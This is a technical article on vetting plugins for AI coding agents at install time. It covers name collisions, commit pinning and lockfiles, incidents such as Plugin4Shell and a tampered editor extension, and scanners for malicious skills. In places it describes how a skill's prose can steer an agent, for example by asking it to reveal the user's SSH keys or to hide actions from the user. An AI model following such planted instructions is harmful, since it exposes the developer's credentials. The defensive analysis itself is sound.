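# Checking Third-Party Plugins for AI Coding Agents at Install Time: Conflicts, Overrides and Supply-Chain Risk

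## What a coding-agent plugin is and what an install-time check decides

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a codebase, edits its files and runs commands for a developer. Examples include Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. All of them accept extensions, commonly packaged as plugins. A plugin is a directory of instructions, programs and settings that a developer can install in one step. The coding agent that loads a plugin is its host. Many plugins are written by strangers, and a developer who installs several is probably the first to try that combination. An install-time check inspects a plugin after the developer has picked it and before the host loads it.

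Such a check can look for problems other than malice. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from a GitHub issue of 11 September 2026. A developer asked for a project's self-improvement skill (a skill is a named set of instructions for one kind of task). A personal fork of that skill, an altered copy under the same name, ran instead and targeted an unrelated repository. The developer noticed only after reading the output.

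Nothing in that account suggests that either copy was harmful, so a scan for malicious code would presumably have passed both. A check that compared the names of the skills on that machine would have helped. Cursor has had a milder form of the same problem. In the forum thread *Workspace Skill Resolution Issue with Identical Skill Names*, a user with several repositories open in one workspace reported that a skill vanished from the menu when two repositories had a skill of that name. Someone confirmed the bug in a reply and recommended renaming the folders.

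### What a plugin can contain, and with what privileges

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, states the general rule: "what the plugin runs, it runs as you." A program inside a plugin has the same rights on the computer as the developer who uses it. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, writes that this includes access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, and that the marketplace has no central vetting, code signing or runtime sandbox. Each named thing that a plugin provides is a capability. The kinds of capability differ mostly in what triggers them and in whether the model or the developer has any control before they act.

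A skill is a directory containing a file called SKILL.md, which holds instructions, and sometimes scripts. The instructions have no privileges of their own, so the model follows them with whatever tools and permissions the session already has. But Claude Code gives skills two further powers. A line in the file's header can pre-approve tools, so that the model uses them without asking while the skill is active. A skill can also embed shell commands, which Claude Code runs before the model sees the instructions, pasting the output into them. Anthropic provides a setting that turns these embedded commands off.

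Commands are prompts that the developer runs by typing a slash and a name. Claude Code has merged them with skills. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a command file named deploy and a skill named deploy both create `/deploy` and work the same way.

The main model can hand a task to a sub-agent, a separate worker with its own instructions. Claude Code is stricter with sub-agents. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, a plugin's sub-agents cannot bring their own hooks, tool servers or permission mode, for security reasons.

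Hooks need the most attention. A hook is a command that the host runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call, without the model choosing to run it. Claude Code has about thirty of these events. A hook can run a shell script or send event details to a web address, and one that fires before a tool call can block the call. Hooks also act on work unrelated to their own plugin. For example, a hook that reformats files after every edit will reformat files that another plugin's skill has just written. Claude Code also has monitors, which are background shell commands that last for the whole session. They run unsandboxed at the same level of trust as hooks and keep running even if the developer disables the plugin mid-session.

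An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. It can run remotely or on the developer's machine. Claude Code starts a plugin's servers automatically once the plugin is enabled. Anthropic reviews connectors before listing them in its directory but does not audit any MCP server for security, so a listing is weak evidence of safety.

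### How the model chooses a skill

Consider an invented skill, `draft-notes`, whose SKILL.md reads as follows:

```
---
name: draft-notes
description: Drafts release notes from merged pull requests.
  Use when the user asks for a changelog.
---
List the pull requests merged since the last tag.
Group them under Added, Changed and Fixed.
Never create a tag or a commit.
```

Selection has two stages. In the first, the host places only the name and description of each available skill in the model's context. Claude Code cuts off each description at 1,536 characters. The model compares the developer's request with this list and picks one skill or none. In the second stage, the host loads the body of the chosen skill, which is the part below the second line of dashes. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* says that the model reads any further files later, and only as needed. A developer can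 skip the first stage by typing the skill's name as a command.

The rule against tags and commits is in the body of `draft-notes`. A model therefore chooses between this skill and another one for changelogs without the rule in its context, even though the rule may be the whole reason the team installed the skill. Yan and colleagues stress that the choice is based on a few hundred characters per skill, while the requirements are usually in text that the host has not yet loaded.

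An install-time check has the whole directory on disk, so it can compare the skills' bodies as well as their descriptions. But it runs before the developer has written a request, and whether two skills compete can depend on how that request is worded.

Space on the list is also limited. *Packaged, But Not Portable* (Sahu, 2026) mentions a host that gives the list 2% of the context window and silently omits whatever doesn't fit. On such a host, installing another plugin could push an older skill off the list even if the two have different names and functions.

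### From marketplace to session

A marketplace is a catalogue from which a host installs plugins. For Claude Code, it is a repository or directory with a file that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Claude Code adds Anthropic's official marketplace automatically unless an organisation's policy blocks it. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* gives the command for adding any other marketplace as `/plugin marketplace add` followed by the repository's owner and name.

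The developer then installs a plugin by name, for example `commit-commands@claude-plugins-official`, and picks a scope. User scope enables the plugin in every project on that computer, and local scope enables it for one developer in one repository. Project scope records the plugin in a settings file shared by everyone who works in the repository, though each of them still installs a copy. Claude Code puts the plugin's files under `~/.claude/plugins/` and marks it as enabled in the settings. The plugin takes effect only when a session starts or the developer reloads plugins. Its servers then start, its hooks run when their events occur, and the names and descriptions of its skills join the list given to the model on every turn.

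The obvious time to check a plugin is after it has been copied to disk and before it loads, when all its files can be read and none of its components have started. However, any folder in a skills directory that contains a plugin manifest loads in the next session without a marketplace or an install step. If the folder came with a cloned repository, the developer must first accept a workspace trust dialog. A check that runs only with the install command would miss these plugins, so it also has to monitor the skills directories.

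The check also has to run on each developer's machine. Even by reviewing their entire repository, a project's maintainers can't see the personal skills in a contributor's home directory, which is where the fork in the self-improvement case came from.

### The Agent Plugins format

Claude Code uses Anthropic's own plugin format, whereas Agent Plugins 1.0.0 is an open specification for plugin layout, meant to let different hosts load the same directory. Sahu traced its publication to a signed commit of 24 July 2026. Its maintainers, from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, announced it on 6 August, and Google joined that day. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* lists ChatGPT and Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as supporting it at launch. Crosley's *Agent Plugins 1.0* points out that Anthropic is not among the maintainers, although it created both of the component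 formats that the specification packages.

A small plugin in this format, built around the skill above, could look like this:

```
release-helper/
├── plugin.json
├── skills/
│   └── draft-notes/
│       ├── SKILL.md
│       └── scripts/
│           └── list-merges.sh
├── mcp.json
└── com.github.copilot/
```

The file `plugin.json` is the manifest, which names and describes the plugin:

```
{
  "$schema": "<identifier of the 1.0.0 manifest schema>",
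  "name": "release-helper",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "description": "Drafts release notes"
}
```

The format has two portable component types, skills and MCP servers. A host looks for skills in the immediate subdirectories of `skills/` and for servers in `mcp.json`. The manifest cannot change these locations and does not list the components, so a checker must download the plugin's directory and walk through it to find out what the plugin provides. In Claude Code's format, by contrast, the manifest is optional and can point to components in other places or define them inline, according to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*.

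Commands, hooks and sub-agents are outside the portable part of the package because hosts do not yet share formats for them. A host that supports them reads them from a directory named after a reversed internet domain, which other hosts ignore. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* uses `com.github.copilot/`. This directory is the only part of the package for which the specification has no rules on discovery, validation or failure. It contains the hooks, which run without any decision by the model, and a checker that supports only the portable format will miss them.

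The manifest is closed, meaning that the specification permits ten top-level fields and no others. Only `$schema` and `name` are compulsory. Faults have very different consequences:

| Fault | What a conforming host must do |
|---|---|
| `plugin.json` leads to a file outside the plugin's directory | Reject the plugin |
| `$schema` or `name` is missing or invalid, or another permitted field has the wrong type | Reject the plugin and run none of its components |
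| The host does not support the declared version of the format | Reject the plugin |
| The manifest has an unknown top-level field, or its `extensions` field is not an object | Report and ignore the field, then load the rest |
| `skills/` or `mcp.json` is absent | Carry on without an error |
| One skill breaks the rules for SKILL.md files | Skip that skill |
| `mcp.json` is not valid JSON or targets a different version from the manifest | Load no servers, but keep the skills |
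| One server entry is invalid, or its server fails to start | Do without that server |

The row on unknown fields matters when one plugin needs another. If the plugin's author lists the other plugin under `dependencies` in the manifest, the host ignores the field and loads the plugin without it. Sahu, who found that only 6.2% of 68,072 plugins passed validation, considers this worse than rejecting the plugin because nothing reports the loss. However, the specification requires hosts to report ignored fields, so the loss is silent only when a host doesn't comply. Whether or not the host reports them, an install-time check should show the developer every ignored field, because each contains information from the plugin's author that the host is about to discard.

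All of these rules concern the plugin's form, so a plugin can follow them and still steal credentials. The ban on paths that lead outside the directory applies to the files in the package and doesn't limit what a server does once it is running. The server's code may not even be in the package, because an entry in `mcp.json` may name a general launcher such as `npx`, which can download a program when the session starts.

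The rest is up to the hosts. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, say that version 1 has no install mechanism, permission model, sandboxing requirement or provenance check. They justify this by arguing that an editor, a command-line tool and a managed enterprise platform have different responsibilities to their users. Kirschner (2026), writing for the specification's steering committee in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, also says that each host is responsible for distribution, runtime permissions and trust.

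The argument is good for approval dialogs and enterprise policy but much less convincing for names. Sahu points out that the specification has no way to distinguish identical capability names, no rule for which one takes precedence, and no relations between plugins. With two packages installed, the order of precedence therefore depends on what the host happens to do. Hou and colleagues count it as a merit that there is "no precedence order to learn", but this is true only within a single package, where every component has one location.

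### Admission control and its three questions

Admission control means deciding whether to accept, change, hold or refuse a plugin before the host loads it. The term is older than coding agents. In Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster of machines, admission controllers intercept a request after the system has authenticated and authorised its sender, and they can alter or refuse it before the cluster stores the result. Linux's deadline scheduler has an admission test that accepts a new real-time task only if there is enough processor time for that task and all those already accepted.

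Some hosts have such a gate. OpenClaw's *Plugin load pipeline and registry* describes how the host finds candidate plugins at startup, reads their manifests and rejects unsafe ones before loading them. GitHub lets its business customers centrally install or block particular plugins and restrict developers to approved marketplaces. Rules like GitHub's are based on a plugin's name and origin. They would not have stopped the fork, which replaced a skill the project wanted.

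A fuller install-time check covers three questions, starting with whether this is the plugin the developer meant to install. The evidence includes the plugin's source, publisher and exact version, much of which a checker can examine before opening any scripts. The usual safeguard is pinning the installation to one exact version, normally by Git commit hash, so that the host loads what the developer reviewed.

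Whether the plugin is safe by itself depends on its contents. A scanner is a program that inspects a plugin's text and code for malicious or unsafe material. It has to check the prose as carefully as the scripts, because a sentence in SKILL.md can lead the model to run the same command that a script would.

The check also decides whether the plugin fits with what is already installed. Examining the plugin alone can't settle this, so the checker needs an inventory of every capability on the machine, including personal skills and the current project's skills. Its answer goes out of date when the developer adds something else. The Linux scheduler is the closer parallel here, since its decision about a task depends on the other tasks. The fork in the self-improvement case failed on fit, though it would probably have passed on identity and safety because it was a personal copy.

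What happened there was an override: the host loaded one of two capabilities with the same name and hid the other. The host's precedence rule decides which one wins, and hosts differ in their rules. A namespace, a prefix such as the plugin's name, avoids the contest by keeping equal names apart, although two skills with different full names can still get in each other's way. Conflicts come in four kinds:

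- **Same name** (a name collision): two capabilities in one installation claim the same name.
- **Same job** (a same-job overlap): two skills would both answer the same request, whatever their names, as when each of them handles Word documents.
- **Contradictory rules**: two plugins make demands that the agent cannot meet together, such as "commit after every change" and "never commit".
- **Harmful combination**: two plugins are safe apart and dangerous together, as when one reads customer records into the session and the other posts session logs to a public page.

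Contradictory rules are easiest to find when each skill has a contract that explicitly states when the skill applies and what it requires, permits and forbids. Conflict linting compares the contracts of several plugins, without running the plugins, to find rules that an agent cannot follow together.

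## Confirming the publisher, the pinned version and later updates

A developer who installs `release-helper` wants the plugin that a particular person or organisation wrote, in a version that somebody has looked at. A checker can confirm most of this before it reads any of the plugin's instructions. The procedure has six steps:

| Step | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
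| Identify the publisher | Which account controls the source | Who is using that account today, and whether they are honest |
| Resolve the name to one source | That `release-helper` means one particular repository | Whether the developer had that repository in mind |
| Pin a commit | Which exact snapshot of the files the developer wants | Whether the host will install that snapshot |
| Verify the files on disk | That the host has the files of that snapshot | Whether the files are safe, and what they download later |
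| Record the result in a lockfile | That a later check can detect any difference | Whether the first recorded copy was good |
| Repeat for every update | That new files get the same check as the old ones | Anything that changes without an update |

Pinning works because Git computes a commit's hash, a 40-character string, from the commit's contents, including the name and text of every file. Changing one character in a script produces a different hash. A branch or tag is a label that the repository's owner can move to another commit.

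A lockfile lists the exact source and version of everything in an installation, so that another machine can reproduce it or notice a difference. An entry for the invented plugin could look like this:

```
{
  "plugin": "release-helper",
  "marketplace": "team-tools",
  "source": "github:example-org/release-helper",
  "commit": "<40-character commit hash>",
  "files": "<SHA-256 over every file in the installed copy>",
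  "marketplace_entry": "<SHA-256 of the catalogue entry>",
  "servers": {
    "pr-reader": "<SHA-256 of the tool list it advertised>"
  },
  "checked": "2026-12-01"
}
```

The lines for the catalogue entry and the server are there because a commit hash covers only the plugin's own repository.

### Publishers and lookalike names

On most marketplaces a publisher is an account, which can be transferred to a new owner or have its credentials leaked. In *Open VSX security update, October 2025*, Barbero (2025) described developers who had accidentally exposed publishing tokens in public repositories. Some of the tokens belonged to accounts on Open VSX, a registry of editor extensions that supplies Cursor's extension marketplace. Anyone with such a token could presumably publish under the account's name. A familiar publisher is therefore good evidence of who owns the account, but weaker evidence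 of who uploaded the latest version.

Popularity isn't much help in judging a server either. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 MCP servers from the public registry and found no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of problems in its code. After adjusting for code size and age, servers with more stars had lower odds of a serious finding. But a model that combined stars, size, age, maintenance and licence still predicted very little (pseudo-R² = 0.05).

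A checker next has to tie the plugin's name to one source, which is complicated in Claude Code because a plugin can have up to three names. According to Anthropic, the settings file uses the name in the marketplace entry, while skills and commands take their prefix from the name in the manifest. The interface shows a separate display name if there is one, and the marketplace entry can override that display name. Claude Code never uses the display name for lookups, though it may be the only name the developer reads. The checker should show all three names whenever they differ.

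The same name can also refer to different extensions in different registries. *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, by the security firm Koi, describes AI code editors that recommended extensions under names nobody had claimed in Open VSX. An attacker could have registered one and waited for the editor to recommend it. Koi claimed the names first and uploaded harmless placeholders. Its PostgreSQL placeholder collected over 500 installs, even though it had no icon and its description called it a placeholder. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* reports that Pluto Security identified 150 squatted names that could lead developers to an unrelated publisher's package when they moved to an editor that uses Open VSX. None of the samples was actively malicious at the time, but many ran code whenever the editor started.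 A checker should therefore identify an extension by its registry and owner as well as its name.

The command `claude plugin validate` gives an error if a plugin's name could pass as one of Anthropic's. It ignores capitals and treats any run of separators as one, so doubling a hyphen doesn't get around it. The commands that create and tag plugins refuse these names too. However, Anthropic states that Claude Code still installs and loads a plugin with a refused name, so an impostor can skip validation. A simple fix on the installing side is to run the same validator on the downloaded plugin and hold it if this error appears.

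Protecting everyone else's names requires a general test for lookalikes, and most of the evidence on such tests comes from software packages. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for package confusion, in which an attacker gives a malicious package a name that resembles a trusted one. The detector compares each package's name with those of popular packages and flags names that are at most two single-character edits apart. It also compares the names' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place related names close together. Embeddings can catch pairs such as `bz2file` and `bzip`, which look different but suggest the same thing.

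Checking names alone produces too many false alarms. Jiang and colleagues examined 601 packages that an earlier detector had flagged for their names but in which no malware had been found, and judged 77% of them benign. ConfuGuard therefore adds a second stage that checks metadata. Shared maintainers, a clearly different purpose, a licence and a history of updates lower a package's risk score, while a missing description raises it. A language model judges the points that require reading, and the score is a weighted sum. Jiang and colleagues report that this stage cut the false-positive rate from 77% to 13%.

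ConfuGuard's results in production were less reassuring. Over three months, analysts at the security company that deployed it labelled 1,561 flagged packages, 1,260 of them as false positives. Many of these were suspicious packages that the analysts could not easily confirm and left unreviewed, so the true error rate is probably lower. Of the 301 confirmed threats, 63 were malware and 230 were lookalikes that the analysts thought could become harmful later. In a test on 443 real attacks, the metadata stage also wrongly cleared 53.

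Readers should not expect the same figures for plugins, because ConfuGuard covers six registries of packages and AI models, none of which is a plugin marketplace. It mostly uses download counts to decide which names to protect, and a marketplace that is just a Git repository may not have them. It also performs poorly on short names, which are common among skills. One of its rules treats being a near-identical fork of a popular package as evidence that a package is harmless, which would presumably have helped to clear the fork in the self-improvement case. The sensible use of a lookalike alert at install time is to show the developer both names and both owners and ask which one they meant.

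### What a pin covers

The `version` field in a Claude Code manifest is a much weaker pin than a commit hash. It keeps users on one version only until the plugin's author changes the string. Anthropic lists cases where the field pins nothing, including plugins from marketplaces hosted on claude.ai and plugins that load in place from a local marketplace. The string also isn't tied to the plugin's contents, so two developers who both have "1.0.0" could have different files if the author edited the plugin between their installations.

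A commit hash pins a plugin's files but not everything the host loads with them. In Claude Code, a marketplace entry can by default add skills, commands and sub-agents to a plugin that has its own manifest. If the entry declares hooks for an event, they replace the plugin's own hooks for that event. The marketplace's maintainer can therefore change what a plugin does without touching its repository, and checking the plugin's commit would not reveal the change, so the lockfile above includes a hash of the catalogue entry.

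The manifest can also give a web address from which Claude Code fetches a bundled MCP server, and it can name other plugins as dependencies, which Claude Code then enables by default. Each dependency needs its own line in the lockfile, and each remote bundle needs a hash.

### Plugin4Shell

Pinning works only if the host installs the pinned commit. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security firm AIR on 17 September 2026, reports that until the summer of 2026, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never verified that it was the one installed. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could make the host install different code while the pin still looked intact. Anyone who had the plugin was vulnerable, even without clicking on anything.

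The attacker did need control of the repository, which could mean a dishonest author, a stolen maintainer account or a change of ownership. Pinning is supposed to make all three harmless. Organisations that pinned a commit they had reviewed were as exposed as everyone else. AIR adds that a marketplace can't fully fix the flaw, because the host turns the pin into files. The repair is small. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the host has to compare the files in the working directory with the pin and abort if they differ.

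AIR sells a marketplace of its own and says that its customers were unaffected, so it has a commercial interest in the story. But the core of it has support elsewhere. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September and found the missing check in Codex's public list of changes. The position at that date was:

| Host | Fixed version | Evidence |
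|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR; the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a check of plugin commits; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no changelog entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR that it is retiring the program and will not patch it |

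Digital Matters also found no advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE identifier, the standard catalogue number for a known vulnerability. A tool that finds outdated software by checking it against the CVE catalogue would have missed an old copy of Claude Code.

If a team's host lacks the fix, the checker can do the missing comparison itself. It fetches the pinned commit separately, confirms the commit's hash, and compares every file with the copy the host is about to load. An extra file also counts as a mismatch. Running this check on a fixed host takes little effort, and it means the result doesn't depend on the host's own comparison being correct.

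### The tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions served a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. The extension is an add-on for the editor, not a plugin in the sense used here, and Cursor says the attack did not affect plugins from its separate plugin marketplace. But the case shows that a download can be malicious even when its name and publisher are correct.

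Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to a supplier, Fireworks. The attacker used the key to access stored records of coding sessions, found credentials in a few of them, and used those to get further into Cursor's internal tools. The attacker used one stolen credential to place altered copies of the extension directly on the cache that serves the marketplace. Anthropic hadn't published these copies, and the malware was never on Open VSX, the marketplace's source.

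The affected versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users who requested those cached versions that day may have received them. Cursor's first notice named only 2.1.313, so anyone who searched for only that version would have missed 2.1.312. It is safer to assume that an initial list of affected versions is incomplete.

Cursor's *Security notice* says that the extension collected details of the machine and its user, added the attacker's key to those allowed to log in remotely, and tried to open a lasting connection to the attacker's server. The remote login would have failed on most machines because of errors in the code and missing administrator rights. The extension also left behind scripts that kept running on their own, so uninstalling it might not be enough.

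Checking the publisher's name and version number would not have caught the malware. Comparing the download with a copy from Open VSX, or with a hash that Anthropic had published elsewhere, probably would have. The comparison has to use an independent source, because a developer who created a lockfile from Cursor's marketplace that morning would have recorded the malware's hash, and every later check against it would have passed.

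A publisher's signature is a stronger form of the same comparison, because someone who breaks into a cache can't produce one without the publisher's private key. Provenance attestation adds a statement, signed by the build system, of which source code it used to make the package. Kraishan notes that both are largely absent from the MCP ecosystem, and Kapner found no code signing in Claude Code's marketplace. Neither would help against a dishonest publisher or one whose build system has been broken into.

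### Changes after approval

Security engineers call the interval between inspecting something and running it the gap between time of check and time of use. A review can't catch changes made after it, as AIR's test skill of June 2026 illustrates. The firm says that skill reached more than 26,000 agents. AIR also reports the hijacking of 925 skills already in use, through takeovers of their repositories. Zenity Labs, another security research group, found cloned skills that turned malicious after release.

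Older package registries give some idea of how often attackers wait before adding malware. Jiang and colleagues looked at 240 malicious npm packages with confusing names and estimated when each one acquired its malware. Most had it on the first day, but 32 (13.3%) acquired it five or more days after release, so a check on release day would have found no malware in them.

Automatic updates are the easiest way for a plugin to change after installation, and also the easiest to check, because new files arrive on disk and the commit hash changes. Remote instructions are harder to check. If `draft-notes` had the model read the team's current style rules from a web page, the page's owner could rewrite the rules at any time without changing the plugin's commit. A checker can list every outside address in a skill and ask the author to put the text in the package instead.

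Tool servers that run on someone else's machine are the hardest, because the developer never has their code. The best numbers come from Kraishan, who took a snapshot of the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. The study compared successive versions of each and found that:

- 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or endpoints.
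- 40.6% had made at least one silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the description or destination did not.
- 4.2%, or 370 servers, had moved their endpoint to a different host under the same registry name.

Much of the 40.6% may be ordinary editing, because rewritten descriptions count as silent changes and 36.4% of the servers had a rewritten description. The 370 moves matter more, because an installed client would send its traffic to a new host without any notice. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious finding in their code, perhaps because careless maintenance causes both.

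Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so an approval could be out of date the same day. The census also doesn't capture the most important changes, which are to tool definitions, the names and descriptions a model uses to decide what to call. The registry doesn't store these definitions, so a server could rewrite all of them without the registry showing any change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined the tools themselves and found that the latest server versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

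Pinning the version number doesn't prevent a remote service's behaviour from changing. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same test calls to 16 servers repeatedly over 77 days. Seven tools began to give different responses, although every recorded server version stayed the same. Some variation is normal, since a tool that reports current data should give different answers on different days. Still, when a program runs elsewhere, a matching version number is not evidence that it behaves the same way.

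A checker can tie its approval to content. It stores a hash of the tool list and the name of the server's host, compares both at the start of each session, and asks for approval again if either has changed. Kraishan recommends that clients pin the host and package hashes in this way. Rechecking only the servers that have changed before takes less work but misses changes, as *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found when it tested the idea on an 89-day record of an MCP registry. The paper therefore proposes content-bound approval together with regular sweeps of all servers.

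### Pinning or automatic updating

Automatic updates deliver security fixes and malicious releases equally fast, and pinning a version delays both. Which is safer depends on whether the next release is more likely to fix a vulnerability or introduce one, and the developer usually can't know this in advance.

The Cursor incident is a reason to pin versions. The bad versions were available for 11 hours, so a developer who waited a day before accepting any update would have avoided them. But waiting works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime, and it does little against a patient attacker.

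Plugin4Shell is a reason to keep software updated. Anthropic released its fix in June, three months before AIR published the flaw, and none of the nine items in the release notes described it. A developer who read the notes to decide whether to update would have had no reason to hurry. Plugin fixes can also go unmentioned, and plugin authors are less likely than Anthropic to have anyone writing release notes.

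A pinned plugin can also become outdated. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that the share of remote MCP servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. A plugin pinned to an old commit may call a service that has moved or shut down, and if someone else acquires the old address, the plugin will send its requests to them.

A reasonable compromise is to update the host promptly, because it enforces the pins, and to keep plugins pinned. The checker should look for new plugin commits every day and show the developer what has changed. An ordinary update can wait a day or two, but one that fixes a known vulnerability should go through as soon as it passes the checks. To identify those fixes, the checker needs a source of security notices besides the plugin's own release notes.

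The checker should compare the new version with the one the developer approved, not just with the previous release. Otherwise an author can spread a harmful change over several releases, each of which looks harmless compared with the one before. The checker must also check the update against other plugins again, since a new version can add a skill that has the same name or does the same job as one in another plugin.

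## Scanning a plugin for malicious or unsafe content

A plugin can come from the right publisher at the right commit and still be harmful because its author was malicious or careless. The next step is to check the plugin's files, as code and as instructions.

A skill's prose can be as dangerous as a script because the model acts on it with the developer's privileges. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that asks the model to summarise the user's SSH keys in its reply. This request exposes the keys but contains no code for a malware tool to find.

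Scanning a plugin should include inspecting both its instructions and its code, because neither inspection can replace the other. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, labelled 632 flaws in 157 confirmed malicious skills and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md files and 8.5% in executable code. But *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), which covers 67,453 skills from OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub, found that skills there were judged malicious mainly because of malware in their bundled code. A scanner built to assess risky instructions missed most of those skills.

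### The stages of a scanner

Scanners usually run checks that take little compute before those that take more. Two open-source examples are Cisco's *Skill Scanner* and the system described in *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026).

**File and manifest rules** search names, headers and text for known warning signs. Cisco writes many of its rules in YARA, a language that malware analysts use to describe suspicious files. SkillSieve checks text against about 60 patterns and compares each skill's name with those of the 100 most popular skills. It also counts outside web addresses, mentions of sensitive files and urgent phrases such as "do not tell".

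**Static code analysis** parses the scripts without running them. SkillSieve builds a syntax tree of each Python, Bash or JavaScript file and counts the operations that start programs, use the network, read environment variables or execute text as code. Unlike a plain text search, a syntax tree can distinguish a real call from a comment that mentions one.

**Data-flow checks** trace a value from where a script obtains it to where the script uses it. Many legitimate scripts read credentials or make web requests, so sending a credential to an unrelated server is much stronger evidence of malice than either operation alone. Of the 157 malicious skills in Liu, Chen and colleagues' study, 58 both collected credentials and sent data out. Cisco's scanner has a data-flow stage, whereas SkillSieve relies on its language model to connect such operations.

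**A language model** then compares what the plugin claims to do with what it does. SkillSieve asks four separate questions and gets a risk score between 0 and 1 for each:

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| Do the instructions match the stated purpose? | 0.35 |
| Does that purpose need the permissions? | 0.25 |
| Do the instructions hide anything or bypass safeguards? | 0.25 |
| Do the scripts match SKILL.md? | 0.15 |

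A skill with a weighted total of at least 0.4 goes to a jury of three models from different developers. If they disagree, they read each other's evidence and vote again. Two votes for "malicious" are enough to classify the skill as malicious. If only one model still votes "malicious" after the second round, the skill goes to a human for review.

The weights limit each question's contribution to 0.35, so a skill with the worst possible score on one question and zero on the others never reaches the jury. A checker that borrows this design should also send a skill to the jury if it scores very high on any one question.

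Cisco's scanner also has a meta-analyzer, which reviews the findings of the other stages and filters out likely false alarms. Before relying on any scanner, the developer should find out which files it reads. Cisco's *FAQ* says the tool scans Claude Code command files only in its "lenient" mode. A scanner with good rules for skills may have few for hooks and server entries, which also need inspection.

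### A formatting skill that reads environment variables

Suppose that `release-helper` gains a second skill, `format-notes`, with the description "Formats release notes". Its script wraps long lines and adds each contributor's full name:

```
import json, os, sys, textwrap
from urllib.request import Request, urlopen

width = int(os.environ["NOTES_WIDTH"])
token = os.environ["GITHUB_TOKEN"]

def full_name(user):
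    request = Request(
        f"https://api.github.com/users/{user}",
        headers={"Authorization": f"Bearer {token}"},
    )
    return json.load(urlopen(request))["name"]

for line in sys.stdin:
    user, note = line.rstrip("\n").split("\t", 1)
    print(textwrap.fill(f"{note} ({full_name(user)})", width))
```

The script is harmless, but every stage could reasonably report something:

| Stage | Likely finding |
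|---|---|
| File and manifest rules | The script reads two environment variables, and the name of one suggests a credential |
| Static code analysis | The script also makes a network request |
| Data-flow check | `NOTES_WIDTH` only sets the line length, but `GITHUB_TOKEN` goes to `api.github.com` |
| Language model | The description mentions neither a token nor the network |

The first alert is almost automatic because one of the patterns that Liu, Wang and colleagues published matches any line with `os.environ[...]`. That pattern would flag both the line width and the token, and the data-flow check is the first to distinguish them.

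A reviewer still has to decide whether sending the token is legitimate. GitHub issued it, so GitHub is a sensible recipient. But the formatter may not need a token, since GitHub provides public names without one, though it allows fewer requests. The reviewer could ask the author to make the token optional and mention the lookup in the description. If the script sent the token to an unrelated server instead, it would be stealing a credential, but the first two findings in the table would be the same.

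*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), by the maintainers of a library of research skills, reports that certain scanner rules regularly raise false alarms about skills that only use an API key to contact the service the key is for. The maintainers publish their scan results anyway and ask readers to verify each finding against the skill.

### Measured accuracy

A scanner's accuracy depends on the share of malicious skills it catches and the share of harmless skills it flags. Hou and Yang tested SkillSieve on 390 labelled skills, 55 of them malicious. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested Cisco's scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, tested it on 839 malicious and 545 harmless ones.

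| Scanner and setting | Tested by | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSieve, rules and code analysis only | Hou and Yang | 100% | 31.6% |
| SkillSieve, with the four questions | Hou and Yang | 100% | 8.4% |
| SkillSieve, with the jury | Hou and Yang | 94.5% | 1.5% |
| Cisco, default, any alert counts | Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco, with a small language model | Truong-Le and colleagues | 85% | 67% |
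| Cisco, only serious alerts count | Wang and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.1% |

SkillSieve's results look excellent, but they come from its developers and are probably optimistic. Hou and Yang set the first stage's threshold just below the lowest score of any malicious skill in the benchmark, so the stage could not miss any of them. Many of the benchmark's skills also share authors. When Hou and Yang tested an optional machine-learned classifier on skills by authors absent from its training data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.918 to 0.671. The main pipeline doesn't depend on that classifier, but the drop is a reason to expect worse results on unfamiliar plugins.

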